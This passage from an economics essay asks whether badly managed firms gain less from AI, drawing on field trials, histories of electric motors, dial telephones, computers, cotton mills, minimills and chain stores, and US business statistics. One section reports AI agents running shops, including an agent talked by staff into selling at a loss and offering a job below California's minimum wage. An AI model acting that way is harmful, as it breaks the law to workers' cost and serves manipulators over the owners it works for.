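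An average effect of zero can also occur when firms move in opposite directions. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report from the experiment covering 56 firms, found that meeting time fell significantly in as many firms as it rose. Some companies may have used meeting summaries to cancel meetings, while others moved more work into meetings. Chance would also produce about equal numbers of rises and falls, so this is only weak evidence that firms responded differently.

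### Teaching start-ups where to use AI

The start-up experiment in *Mapping AI into Production* comes closer to testing a management decision, because all 515 firms had AI but only some saw case studies of how other companies had reorganised around it. The control firms attended workshops on general entrepreneurship instead. The firms that saw the case studies found 44 per cent more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5 per cent lower, while their demand for labour was about the same.

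These are remarkable effects for a few case studies, but start-up revenue is volatile. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one firm that went from no revenue to $40,000 from four customers during the ten-week programme. The revenue gains were also largest among the top tenth of firms. If one of ten start-ups grows its revenue from $20,000 to $46,000, the average across all ten becomes 1.9 times as high, even though the other nine stay at $1,000 each.

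Not knowing where to use AI seems to hold firms back, and information is cheap to supply, so supplying it could help lagging firms. But the same information helped the best firms most, as the AI adviser seems to have done in Kenya, so spreading it could widen the gap between firms. The two trials share an author, Rembrand Koning, so they are not entirely independent.

Start-ups have little to undo before they reorganise. One start-up in the experiment, a field-services firm, rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collectors as a chain of AI modules. Birch would have to make the same change with dispatchers who have assigned lorries their own way for years. The Mumbai mills that received advice without help implementing it kept few of the new practices, and an established haulier like Birch may resemble those mills more than it resembles a start-up.

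### AI agents in charge of a business

Poor management would matter much less if a firm could buy a manager as software. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses. The agent lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run such a shop.

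Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, after the company switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a way to see what it had paid for each item. One of the most effective changes was a rule requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. People had to design these changes, which resemble the structured practices that management surveys measure.

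Adding a second AI as chief executive helped much less. The chief executive set sales targets and cut discounts by about 80 per cent, but it also tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Both agents ran on the same model, so the chief executive had many of the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. People still stocked the shelves and sorted out the agents' mistakes.

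Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. At its café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers (Fortune, 2026). At its San Francisco store, an agent called Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Luna had written a lateness policy but needed a reminder of it (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). In this case, using an AI manager did not by itself prevent the kind of lapse seen among human managers in Mumbai.

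An AI-run store in San Francisco and an AI-run café in Stockholm are both doing poorly. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a September visit by a reporter, who found no customers and mounting losses, though Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reports that the store's staff are satisfied. The café had fewer than ten purchases on most days in November 2026. On many days, the fees for running the AI matched or exceeded the café's takings, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

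In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents using some of the strongest public models think up businesses and run them with real money. Three models started five businesses each on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A business that sold funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

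Most new businesses would lose money in their first 77 hours, and no human founders started similar ones for comparison. The store and the café also had no human-run equivalents, and they might have failed under anyone. These tests therefore can't show that an AI manager is worse than a typical human one, let alone a bad one. They show that in late 2026 the owner of a struggling shop could not hand it to an AI agent and expect a profit. Anthropic's shop, the most successful of these businesses, had people on hand to help and customers who worked in the building.

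If an agent learns to run one shop well, its owner can copy it to a thousand others far faster than consultants could train a thousand managers. AI management could therefore seem to progress slowly for years and then spread quickly, at least among firms willing to let an agent make decisions.

### Missing comparisons and missing rivals

A direct test of whether AI benefits firms more when they are well managed would improve management in some randomly chosen firms, then give AI to a random half of both the improved firms and the rest. No trial described here did this. Sorting firms by past profits, as the Kenyan trial did, or comparing how much different companies use the same tool does not rule out other explanations.

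Two months or ten weeks is also too short to complete a reorganisation. A Kenyan owner who cut prices in September might have lost money by October and gained regular customers by the following spring. If so, the trial measured the dip in a J-curve but not the recovery. It would also have missed a business that closed the next year because of bad advice.

The AI has also changed since the experiment, in which GPT-4 had only the information that the owner typed into WhatsApp. A current agent with access to a shop's sales records could test a discount for a week and report whether it raised profits, which might prevent the kind of mistake that seems to have hurt weaker owners. Somebody would have to keep the records and stop the discount if it failed. The Copilot figures are also dated because they cover the product's first year, when each firm could buy only 300 licences.

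All of these trials largely leave out the participants' competitors. The 640 Kenyan businesses were spread across the country, so few of them can have competed with each other. A car wash that gets good advice may take customers from the one across the road, but if both get it, each may gain much less, while their customers get a cleaner car for the same price. The start-ups' extra revenue may also include sales that other companies lost, in which case the economy gained less than the firms did.

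The experiments may also understate how much AI could change an industry, because they did not include rivals. A firm that gains 15 per cent can cut its prices, hire its competitors' best workers and open a second site, but not within two months. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether the stronger firms would grow at the expense of the weaker ones.

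## Histories of earlier technologies and the firms that adopted them

The experiments with AI lasted weeks or months. Earlier technologies took decades to spread, long enough for lagging organisations to change or lose their business to others. Existing organisations mostly had to change when factories adopted electric motors, the telephone network adopted automatic switching, and offices and police departments adopted computers. In French cotton spinning, American steel and American retail, new mills and shops displaced many of the old ones. According to the counter-argument, AI's best users will displace other firms in the same way.

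### Electric motors in factories

American factories probably began to drive machinery with electricity in 1883. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machines in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and 78 per cent in 1929.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the machines to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to them. At first, owners just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. Later they divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually they gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space the shafts had taken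 up.

Electric motors themselves saved factories little money. Using them to drive machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so this saved less than 1 per cent of the total. New factory layouts were worth far more. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those manufacturers had chosen to electrify and were willing to talk about it, so a typical factory probably gained less.

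Most factories waited another two decades for these gains, largely because their old equipment still worked. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes a 1990 passage in which the economic historian Paul David gave this explanation. Suppose an old steam mill spends $90 on wages, fuel and cotton for each bale of cloth, and a new electric mill would spend $75. If the new building and machines add $25 a bale, the electric mill's full cost is $100. The steam mill's owner does better to keep it until it wears out, and a rival who builds an electric mill can't profitably undercut it. But if the electric mill's running costs were $60, its full cost would be $85, and the steam mill would soon lose its customers. A well-managed firm would keep its steam engine in the first case, so slow adoption is not in itself a sign of bad management.

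David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that electricity from power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Between 1919 and 1929, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 per cent, and total factor productivity growth in manufacturing rose from less than 1 per cent a year to more than 5 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put more weight on habit, arguing that firms skilled in the old way of working could not see the advantages of a new one. Both explanations predict that old plants will change last, so it is hard to tell which one accounts for late changes, such as that of a shoe factory in Maine that kept its line shafts until 1962.

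It is also unclear how much of the 1920s surge came from electricity. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but electricity was not the only candidate. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 4323* (2023), gives more credit to America's tolerance for creative destruction. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared five countries and found no general productivity bonus from electric power.

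Countries that began electrifying their factories later did it faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as much as American ones. Japan's factories were already more electrified than American ones by 1930. David and Wright attribute this speed to the advantage of copying a method that others had already worked out. But Britain's productivity gains did not match America's, even with similar use of electric power. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937.

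In Japan, electricity helped some small firms survive. Two large companies set out to dominate the country's match industry in the 1920s, but small workshops bought match-making machines that ran on small electric motors and stayed in business. The workshops could afford these motors, though steam engines had been too expensive for them. Cheap AI could likewise give small firms abilities that only large firms could afford before, in which case fewer lagging firms would need to be replaced.

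### Automatic switching at AT&T

The American telephone company AT&T knew about automatic switching and had the money to install it, but took almost 60 years to do so everywhere. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine that connected calls without an operator. AT&T opened its first exchange for dial telephones in November 1919 and closed its last manual one in June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why the change took so long.

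AT&T's engineers expected dial switching machines to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 per cent, and operators made up more than half of the company's workforce. In practice, employment in the local telephone industry fell by about 30 per cent after a city first converted to dial. Exchanges still needed experienced operators for difficult calls, and they hired more managers and engineers.

Some of the delay in replacing telephone operators was technical, because until about 1917 automatic switching machines could not match them for speed and accuracy. Other parts of the business also depended on the operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know the number. Replacing them required new telephones, directories and billing methods, and sometimes new buildings. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, which they couldn't enter on a numbers-only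 dial until letters were added. AT&T also had to win over sceptical regional managers, teach the public to dial and get regulators to approve new prices.

Once AT&T had solved these problems, the size of each city largely determined when it switched to dial service. A network of *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with ten times as many subscribers has about a hundred times as many possible connections. Operators found large networks much harder to run, and machines saved the most money there. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7 per cent of those outside the largest 500.

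The 60-year figure exaggerates how long most customers waited. Dial telephones were 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940, so the company probably passed the halfway mark around 1936, 17 years after it began switching. The island that switched last had about 2,000 people. The effect on the economy as a whole depended on the share of calls that machines connected, not on the date of the last manual exchange.

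Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that weak competition explains why AT&T was slow to automate, because the company wanted to grow and regulators let it raise prices to pay for new equipment. They point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But the state ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison doesn't show whether competition would have sped up automation.

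Some independent American companies installed Strowger's machines years before AT&T did, especially in small rural exchanges that struggled to provide service around the clock. This suggests that firms with less invested in the old system could move sooner, and that automatic switching could be worthwhile in a small town if it improved service as well as lowering costs. Feigenbaum and Gross argue, however, that competition would have split the customers between several companies, leaving each with fewer over which to spread the cost. They cite a study which found that cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns.

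### Computers in foreign-owned plants and police departments

Research on computers tests the role of management more directly. From 1980 to 1995, output per hour grew by 2.3 per cent a year in Europe and 1.3 per cent in the United States. From 1995 to 2006, it grew by 1.4 per cent a year in Europe and 2.2 per cent in the United States, so American output per hour rose by about 9 per cent relative to Europe's over those 11 years. Europe kept up in making computers and semiconductors but fell behind in industries that used computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale.

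American firms might have used computers better because of their management, or because the United States had more competition, lighter regulation and a larger market. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, separated these explanations by studying American-owned businesses in Europe. If location alone explained the difference, those businesses should have done no better than other businesses there.

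Their model formalises the claim that poorly managed firms gain less from a technology. A 1 per cent increase in a firm's computers raises its output by (α + σ*O*) per cent, where *O* measures the firm's management and organisation. If σ is positive, better-managed firms gain more from the same percentage increase in computers, whereas if σ is zero, all firms gain the same percentage of output and badly managed firms fall no further behind.

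Records of more than 11,000 British workplaces supported a positive σ. American-owned workplaces used more computers, and got more output from them, than British-owned or other foreign-owned ones. In a 2026 talk that became IESE Insight's *How to put AI to work in your organization*, Sadun said American firms' return on computers was twice that of domestic firms. A return twice as large can still be small, however. If a 1 per cent increase in computers raised output by 0.02 per cent in a domestic firm and 0.04 per cent in an American one, doubling the number of computers would raise output by 1.4 and 2.8 per cent respectively.

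Bloom and colleagues compared workplaces before and after a takeover, because American companies might have bought workplaces that were already good with computers. Workplaces became more productive in their use of computers after an American multinational took them over, but not after a multinational from another country did. Neither location nor the general disruption of a takeover can explain this difference.

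The takeover test does not show what the American owners changed. The British records contain no management scores, so the researchers turned to a smaller set of firms with scores in seven European countries. American firms scored higher on how they hired, rewarded, promoted and dismissed people, and these practices accounted for most of their advantage with computers. The new owners may also have brought better software or a better choice of products, and they may have picked workplaces with unusual room for improvement. The takeover test is still stronger evidence than any comparison of AI users so far, because it follows the same workplace under different management.

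A takeover can also improve a lagging firm without the firm first losing its customers. A competent buyer could acquire Birch, the badly managed haulier, and keep its lorries, drivers and contracts. The owner must be willing to sell, and the buyer must have managers to spare.

Police departments are a useful comparison with firms because they can't lose their customers to a rival. Garicano and Heaton (2007), in *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*, followed American departments from 1987, when fewer than a fifth of them used any computers, to 2003, when more than nine in ten did. Computers alone led to no measurable fall in crime or rise in the clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police solve. Departments that kept records on computers reported 10 per cent more offences, which could have hidden a benefit, but allowing for this did not reveal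 one.

Police departments did better when they combined computers with a set of practices called Compstat, which began in New York. Commanders met regularly to discuss crime in their areas, answered for the results and moved officers to where the figures showed problems. Clearance rates were 2.2 percentage points higher in departments that had the whole set, according to the 2007 paper, though Garicano gives 3.2 points in Silicon Continent. Individual practices had no clear effect on their own. Garicano and Heaton warn that departments that adopted the whole set may have been better run in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit. At least part of the method didn't need a computer, since Jack Maple, the transit police officer behind Compstat, had earlier mapped crimes in crayon on 55 feet of wall.

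Firms took years to benefit fully from computers, even though computers did not require new buildings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which the productivity gains from computers peaked after about seven years. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, describe a study of hospitals that installed electronic medical records. Six years later, hospitals in places with few specialists in health information technology had much higher costs and little benefit.

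### French cotton mills

Harold Catling, a historian of spinning machinery, estimated that Indian hand spinners needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton, while power-assisted machines of about 1795 needed around 300 hours of labour. But the machines required factories, and French owners who had sent cotton out to people's homes had to learn to design a mill, power it and keep a large workforce to a timetable.

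Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, compared surveys of French mills from 1806 and the 1840s. In 1806, mills with broadly the same technology differed widely in output per worker. By the 1840s, average output per worker had risen greatly, mainly because the least productive mills had disappeared. The best mills had improved much less. In papermaking and metalworking, which had used large workplaces before they adopted new machines, productivity rose more evenly across plants.

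The history of the early mills is the closest historical parallel to the claim that bad organisation, rather than a lack of technology, could hold back AI. It also fits the hypothesis that innovation first widens the gaps between firms and a shakeout then narrows them. The researchers attribute the early gaps to trial and error. Few of the early mills survived, and later entrants could copy the designs that had worked.

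The shakeout among French spinning mills took more than 30 years. The machines had a huge advantage over hand spinners, but the gap between a well-run and a badly run mill was far smaller. France also banned most imports of British yarn for much of the period, which sheltered weak mills from their strongest competitors. The French case is therefore good evidence that moderate differences in organisation can last for decades, but it is of little use for judging whether a firm could survive a gap as large as the one between a mill and a hand spinner.

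### Steel minimills

A traditional, "integrated" steelworks makes iron from ore in a blast furnace and turns it into steel. A minimill skips the first step by melting scrap in an electric furnace, so it can be much smaller and cheaper to build. Minimills spread in the United States from the 1960s, often run by new companies, and had about half the market by 2002.

Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2015), in *Reallocation and Technology*, used records of individual steel plants from 1963 to 2002 to measure how minimills affected the industry's productivity. About a third of the industry's growth in total factor productivity came from minimills replacing integrated steelworks. Competition from minimills also raised the average productivity of integrated steelworks, partly because the least productive ones closed. By the end of the period, the surviving steelworks had roughly caught up with the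 minimills.

Competition therefore took customers from the old producers and also forced them to improve. A forecast that counts only the market share of new firms would leave out that improvement. If new hauliers built around AI took a fifth of the freight market and pushed the rest to reorganise, the total gain could be far larger than the new firms' own output.

Integrated steelmakers lost business to minimills one product at a time. Minimills, which melt scrap, first made reinforcing bars and other simple products in which impurities mattered little. The integrated steelmakers mostly gave up these markets but kept the market for steel sheet, where carmakers and appliance makers needed higher quality. Minimills could not make sheet competitively until 1989, when Nucor opened a minimill in Indiana that used a new method of casting thin slabs. The integrated steelmakers therefore held on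 mainly where the new technology was not yet good enough, and their position weakened when it improved.

### American chain stores

In retail, the new competitors were mostly new branches of existing companies. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s*, used census records of individual shops from 1987 to 1997 and found that virtually all of the growth in labour productivity came from more productive shops opening and less productive ones closing. Typically, a national chain opened a branch while an independent shop closed.

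Retail can become more productive as new shops replace old ones, even if no surviving shop improves. Suppose two shops of equal size each sell $100,000 of goods per worker. If one closes and a chain opens a shop of the same size that sells $130,000 per worker, the average rises by 15 per cent, even though the other shop has changed nothing. Sales per worker leave out some of what customers value, such as advice or a shop within walking distance, so the real improvement may be smaller.

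Walmart's growth gives an idea of how quickly a more productive firm can gain market share. The McKinsey Global Institute (2001), in *US Productivity Growth, 1995–2000*, estimated that Walmart sold 40 per cent more per worker than its competitors in 1987, when it had 9 per cent of the general merchandise market. By 1995 its lead was 48 per cent and its market share was 27 per cent. Its rivals then copied many of its methods and raised their own productivity by 28 per cent in four years.

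Walmart's lead of 40 per cent was enough to triple its market share in eight years, and it was smaller than Cedar's 50 per cent lead over Birch. The Mumbai textile firms did not drive out their rivals after a gain of 17 per cent. One difference is that Walmart could hire managers, train them in a standard way of running a shop and send them to the next town, whereas the Mumbai families could expand only as far as their relatives could supervise.

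Online shopping spread more slowly in the same industry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that it made up 0.2 per cent of American retail sales in 1999 and was only approaching 10 per cent almost two decades later. Over that period, warehouse stores and supercentres changed retail more. Supercentres used existing roads, suppliers and shopping habits, while online shops needed a new delivery system and customers who trusted it. Even new firms were slowed by the need for customers to change.

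### What set the pace

| Change | Rough time | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors reach half of factory power | 35 years | Old plants still usable, expensive electricity, unfamiliar layouts |
| Dial telephones reach half of AT&T's telephones | 17 years | Links with the rest of the business, small gains in small towns |
| Gains from a firm's computers peak | 7 years | New processes and training |
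| Least productive French spinning mills disappear | Over 30 years | Trial and error, protection from imports |
| Minimills reach half of the American steel market | About 40 years | Poor quality in some products, old steelworks still usable |
| Walmart goes from 9 to 27 per cent of its market | 8 years | Opening and staffing new shops |

Minimills took longer to win half of the steel market than AT&T took to convert half of its telephones, although minimills were competing hard for customers and AT&T had few rivals. The two times measure different things, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they cast doubt on the idea that new competitors always bring change faster than existing organisations do.

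Change was slow in factories and steel largely because equipment lasts a long time. An old steam mill or blast furnace can stay in use until a newcomer's full costs fall below the cost of running it. So a moderate advantage from AI might take decades to displace old firms, while a very large one could displace them before their equipment wears out.

At first, few firms knew how to organise around a new technology, but that knowledge became easier to copy. Owners of French mills and of the first factories with electric motors had to experiment, while later mills and Japanese factories could use designs that others had tested. Walmart's rivals improved quickly once they had a successful model to copy. If AI follows this pattern, change will be slowest before anyone knows how to organise a firm well around it, and the differences between firms in that period won't reliably predict how long laggards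 will stay behind.

Competition sped up change, but how much depended on whether the better firms could expand. Police departments had no competitors and could buy computers for years without benefiting from them. Steam-powered factories had plenty of competitors, but many had the same old equipment. Retail changed fastest, as chain stores had a better method and could repeat it in hundreds of towns.

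These six cases are not a random sample, because economists tend to write about technologies whose slow spread needs explaining. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which farmers adopted quickly where it suited local conditions, and vaccines and antibiotics, which spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century. None of these required users to reorganise much. Some uses of AI, such as detecting fraudulent payments, also require few changes to existing work.

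### Whether AI is different

Adopting AI avoids several of the delays in these histories. An accountancy firm can reorganise around AI without a new building, and it loses little by replacing its old computers. Electric motors are therefore a poor guide to AI in office work, though a better one for factories and haulage. Ordinary computers are a closer comparison. They didn't need new buildings either, but still took about seven years to give their full benefit, which suggests a delay of years rather than decades for offices.

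AI can also be supplied much faster than electricity was. Factories had to wait for power stations and cables, while a new AI model can reach customers worldwide on the day of its release if there is enough computing capacity to run it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that once one machine has learned a skill, others can copy it over a network. Walmart had to train people for each new shop, but a company could copy a capable AI manager to a new site almost immediately.

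Making a technology available quickly speeds up its simple uses more than its complicated ones. Agrawal and colleagues reinterpret a survey of nearly 87,000 American workplaces in 2000, when the internet was still new to business. Workplaces in small towns were somewhat more likely than those in big cities to use basic tools such as email, probably because cheap communication was worth more to them. Big cities were ahead in advanced software for managing operations, which takes expertise to install. Similarly, a large share of workers already use chatbots, but this is weak evidence of how soon their employers will reorganise. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) found in *General Purpose Technologies* that electricity was more widely adopted than information technology, even though information technology was in some ways more revolutionary.

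AI can cut much larger costs than electric motors did. Agrawal and colleagues argue that forecasts should consider what each technology is good for, as well as how hard it is to adopt. Motors cut fuel bills by a quarter, but fuel was at most 3 per cent of costs, so factories had to reorganise to gain much. In an office where salaries are 60 per cent of costs, AI that did a quarter of the work could save up to 15 per cent of costs without a new layout. The firm would have to cut staff or find more work for them, but the potential saving is large enough for even an inattentive owner to notice.

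AI may also require fewer changes elsewhere in a business, because it can work with speech, emails and documents meant for people. AT&T's machines responded only to pulses from a dial, so the company had to change its telephones, directories and numbers. An AI operator could have listened to the caller and connected the call without anyone needing a new telephone. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that a firm can adapt a technology to its existing system as well as adapt the system to the technology. The old system may then limit the gain, as it did in factories that connected a motor to their old shafts.

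AI can help to plan and carry out its own installation, whereas a motor could not draw up a new factory layout. How much time this saves depends on which parts of the job AI can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that firms installing large business software systems almost always spend several times more on redesigning processes and training staff than on the hardware and software. Suppose a firm faces a bill of $1m for software and $4m for redesign and training. If AI makes the software free, the total falls by 20 per cent, to $4m. If it also halves the cost of redesign and training, the total falls by 60 per cent, to $2m.

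Two companies that Sadun studied had trouble getting staff to change how they worked. One gave an AI assistant to its whole sales force, and use rose above 20 per cent, then fell to about 5 per cent within weeks. The sales engineers had targets to meet and no time to work around the tool's mistakes. The company started again with a few enthusiasts and set usage targets only after this group had found the best applications. The other company, a large bank, automated routine tasks in its branches and asked staff to spend the time saved on more complex work such as loans. Productivity rose, but the staff went on doing the easy tasks, perhaps because they had years of experience with those and little with loans.

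An AI agent that handled the loans itself would avoid the bank's problem, and a better assistant might have kept the sales engineers' attention. IESE Insight also reports that some large banks have moved very quickly from simple chatbots to AI agents, and then to systems that coordinate several agents. These banks are heavily regulated and have old systems, so judging by the earlier histories, they should have been among the slowest to change. But they have the money and specialists to do the work, which Birch lacks.

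## Business statistics on how fast output moves between firms

National business statistics cover nearly every industry, including those where little changed, so they give a better idea than histories of a few technologies of how fast good firms ordinarily take business from bad ones. In the United States, good firms do so slowly, and more slowly than they did in the 1980s.

### Turnover of firms, jobs and output

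In the second quarter of 2025, growing and newly opened American workplaces added jobs equal to 5.7 per cent of private employment, and shrinking and closing ones cut 6.0 per cent, according to federal figures reported in Right Now Oregon's *Nationwide private sector job losses exceed gains in second quarter 2025* (2026). Many of these changes reverse within months, as when a beach hotel closes for the winter, so the 47 per cent a year that four such quarters would add up to overstates lasting change. Annual job reallocation adds the jobs gained at growing workplaces to those lost at shrinking ones from one year to the next. *Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level* (Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis, 2024) reports that it averaged 33.3 per cent in the 1980s and 27.3 per cent between 2000 and 2019. The paper's figures imply about 25 per cent for the 2010s.

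Firms also close often. *How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2016) found that in American data for 1983 to 2013, about 8 per cent of firms with below-average employment disappeared each year, as did about 6 per cent of larger firms. New employers appear at a roughly similar rate. In the European Union, about one business in ten is new each year, but that count includes many self-employed people with no staff, so it is only loosely comparable with the American figures.

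High turnover among firms moves little output, because most of the firms that close are tiny. Suppose a haulage industry has 90 firms with two lorries each and ten with 82 each, or 1,000 lorries in all. If nine of the small firms close in a year, the industry loses 9 per cent of its firms but only 1.8 per cent of its lorries, and nine similar start-ups may replace them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 939,000 jobs lost to permanent closures in one recent quarter, about 0.7 per cent of private employment.

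Plant openings and closures account for a larger share of jobs over longer periods. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, cite research on American manufacturing in which plants less than a year old had 1 per cent of the jobs, and plants that would close within a year had 2 per cent. Plants less than ten years old had 26 per cent, and those that would close within ten years had 28 per cent.

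Foster and colleagues also measured output directly, and found that between 1977 and 1987 growing and new factories added output equal to 49 per cent of the manufacturing total, while shrinking and closing factories lost 34 per cent. At most, then, 34 per cent moved from one factory to another. About four fifths of such movement was within narrowly defined industries, which makes about 27 per cent of output in ten years, or a little under 3 per cent a year. This figure exaggerates the shift towards better factories, because customers also move for reasons unrelated to productivity.

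The newest figures show no AI-driven surge in job turnover. Employers added 7.4 million jobs and cut 7.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, down from 7.6 and 7.9 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026). A rise in new businesses during the pandemic may have ended the long decline in turnover, but the annual series described in the Census Bureau's *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (2025) stops in 2023. Job counts could also miss an effect of AI. If Cedar wins Birch's customers and serves them without hiring anyone, the statistics record Birch's lost jobs but no growth at Cedar.

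### Where productivity growth comes from

An industry's productivity is the average of its firms' productivity, weighted by their size. It can rise because firms improve, because better firms grow at the expense of worse ones, or because good firms open and bad ones close. Economists separate these sources with a simple piece of accounting. Here is an invented haulage industry before and after ten years:

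| Haulier | Share of workers | Value added per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 40% → 50% | $90,000 → $100,000 |
| Birch | 40% → 30% | $60,000 → $60,000 |
| Elm (closes) | 20% → 0 | $50,000 |
| Fir (opens) | 0 → 20% | $80,000 |

The industry's average rises from $70,000 to $84,000 per worker. Of that $14,000:

- Improvement within firms adds $4,000, which is Cedar's gain of $10,000 times its original 40 per cent share.
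- Shifts between firms add $3,000. Cedar began $20,000 above the average and gained ten points of share, which adds $2,000. Birch began $10,000 below and lost ten points, which adds $1,000.
- A "cross" term adds $1,000, because Cedar improved and grew at the same time.
- Fir's entry adds $2,000, since it has 20 per cent of the workers and is $10,000 above the old average.
- Elm's exit adds $4,000, since it had 20 per cent of the workers and was $20,000 below.

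Foster and colleagues applied this method to American factories. Total factor productivity in the average industry rose by about 10 per cent between 1977 and 1987. Improvement within plants accounted for 48 per cent of the rise, shifts between plants for −8 per cent, the cross term for 34 per cent, and entry and exit for 26 per cent. They then used a second method, which averages each plant's market share over the decade and so is less affected by measurement errors. It gave 65 per cent for improvement within plants, 10 per cent for shifts between them, and 25 per cent for entry and exit.

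Entry and exit contributed only about 2.6 percentage points of growth in ten years, and this figure hardly depends on the method. Everything except improvement within plants contributed 3.6 to 5.3 points in total, or at most about half a point a year. Entry and exit contributed a larger share of growth in downturns, so a recession might speed up the replacement of firms that use AI badly.

A new factory counts as an entrant in these figures even if an existing company built it. Garcia-Macia and colleagues studied companies instead, in all private industries except farming. They could not observe innovations, so they inferred them from changes in employment. In their model, a firm that takes over a rival's product grows suddenly, while one that improves its own product grows gradually. They chose the rates of each kind of innovation that best reproduced the mix of sudden and gradual changes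 in the data.

Firms under five years old produced 21 per cent of productivity growth between 2003 and 2013, down from 32 per cent between 1983 and 1993. Older firms produced the other 79 per cent in the later period. In that period, firms improving their own products accounted for 73 per cent of growth, while firms of any age taking over rivals' products accounted for only 23 per cent.

These shares depend on a model that fits some of the data poorly. Firms whose employment grew less than threefold over five years created 36 per cent of new jobs in reality but only 21 per cent in the model. The 79 per cent also doesn't measure what laggards contribute, because most good firms are more than five years old. An AI-native firm founded in 2024 would count as an incumbent in 2029. Some firms presumably improve their products because a rival is about to take their customers, as the steelworks did.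 The accounting attributes all of that improvement to the firm that made it and none to the rival.

### How much faster productive plants grow

The most direct measure of competition's speed is how much faster a productive business grows than an average one. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) found that this difference has shrunk in the United States. The 2018 version of the study compared factories one standard deviation above their industry's average productivity with factories at the average. One standard deviation is a lead of 45 to 50 per cent, about the same as Cedar's over Birch. The table shows how many percentage points faster the more productive factory's employment grew in the following year, counting a closure as a loss of all its jobs.

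| Factory | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech, firm under five years old | 13 | 16 | 9 |
| High-tech, older firm | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Other industries, firm under five years old | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Other industries, older firm | 5 | 5 | just under 5 |

Young firms respond most, perhaps because they are still finding out how good they are. But most output comes from older firms. In an ordinary industry, an older factory with a lead of nearly 50 per cent grew only about 5 points a year faster than the average. Firms' response has fallen since the 1990s, most sharply in high-tech industries. The fall seems to have been milder outside manufacturing, since young high-tech firms' response after 2000 was about two thirds of its 1990s peak across the whole economy, compared with half in manufacturing.

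Decker and colleagues estimate that the weaker response left private-sector productivity about 5 per cent lower in 2013 than it would otherwise have been. That is a modest loss over more than a decade, but the response was already slow before it weakened.

### Why the response weakened

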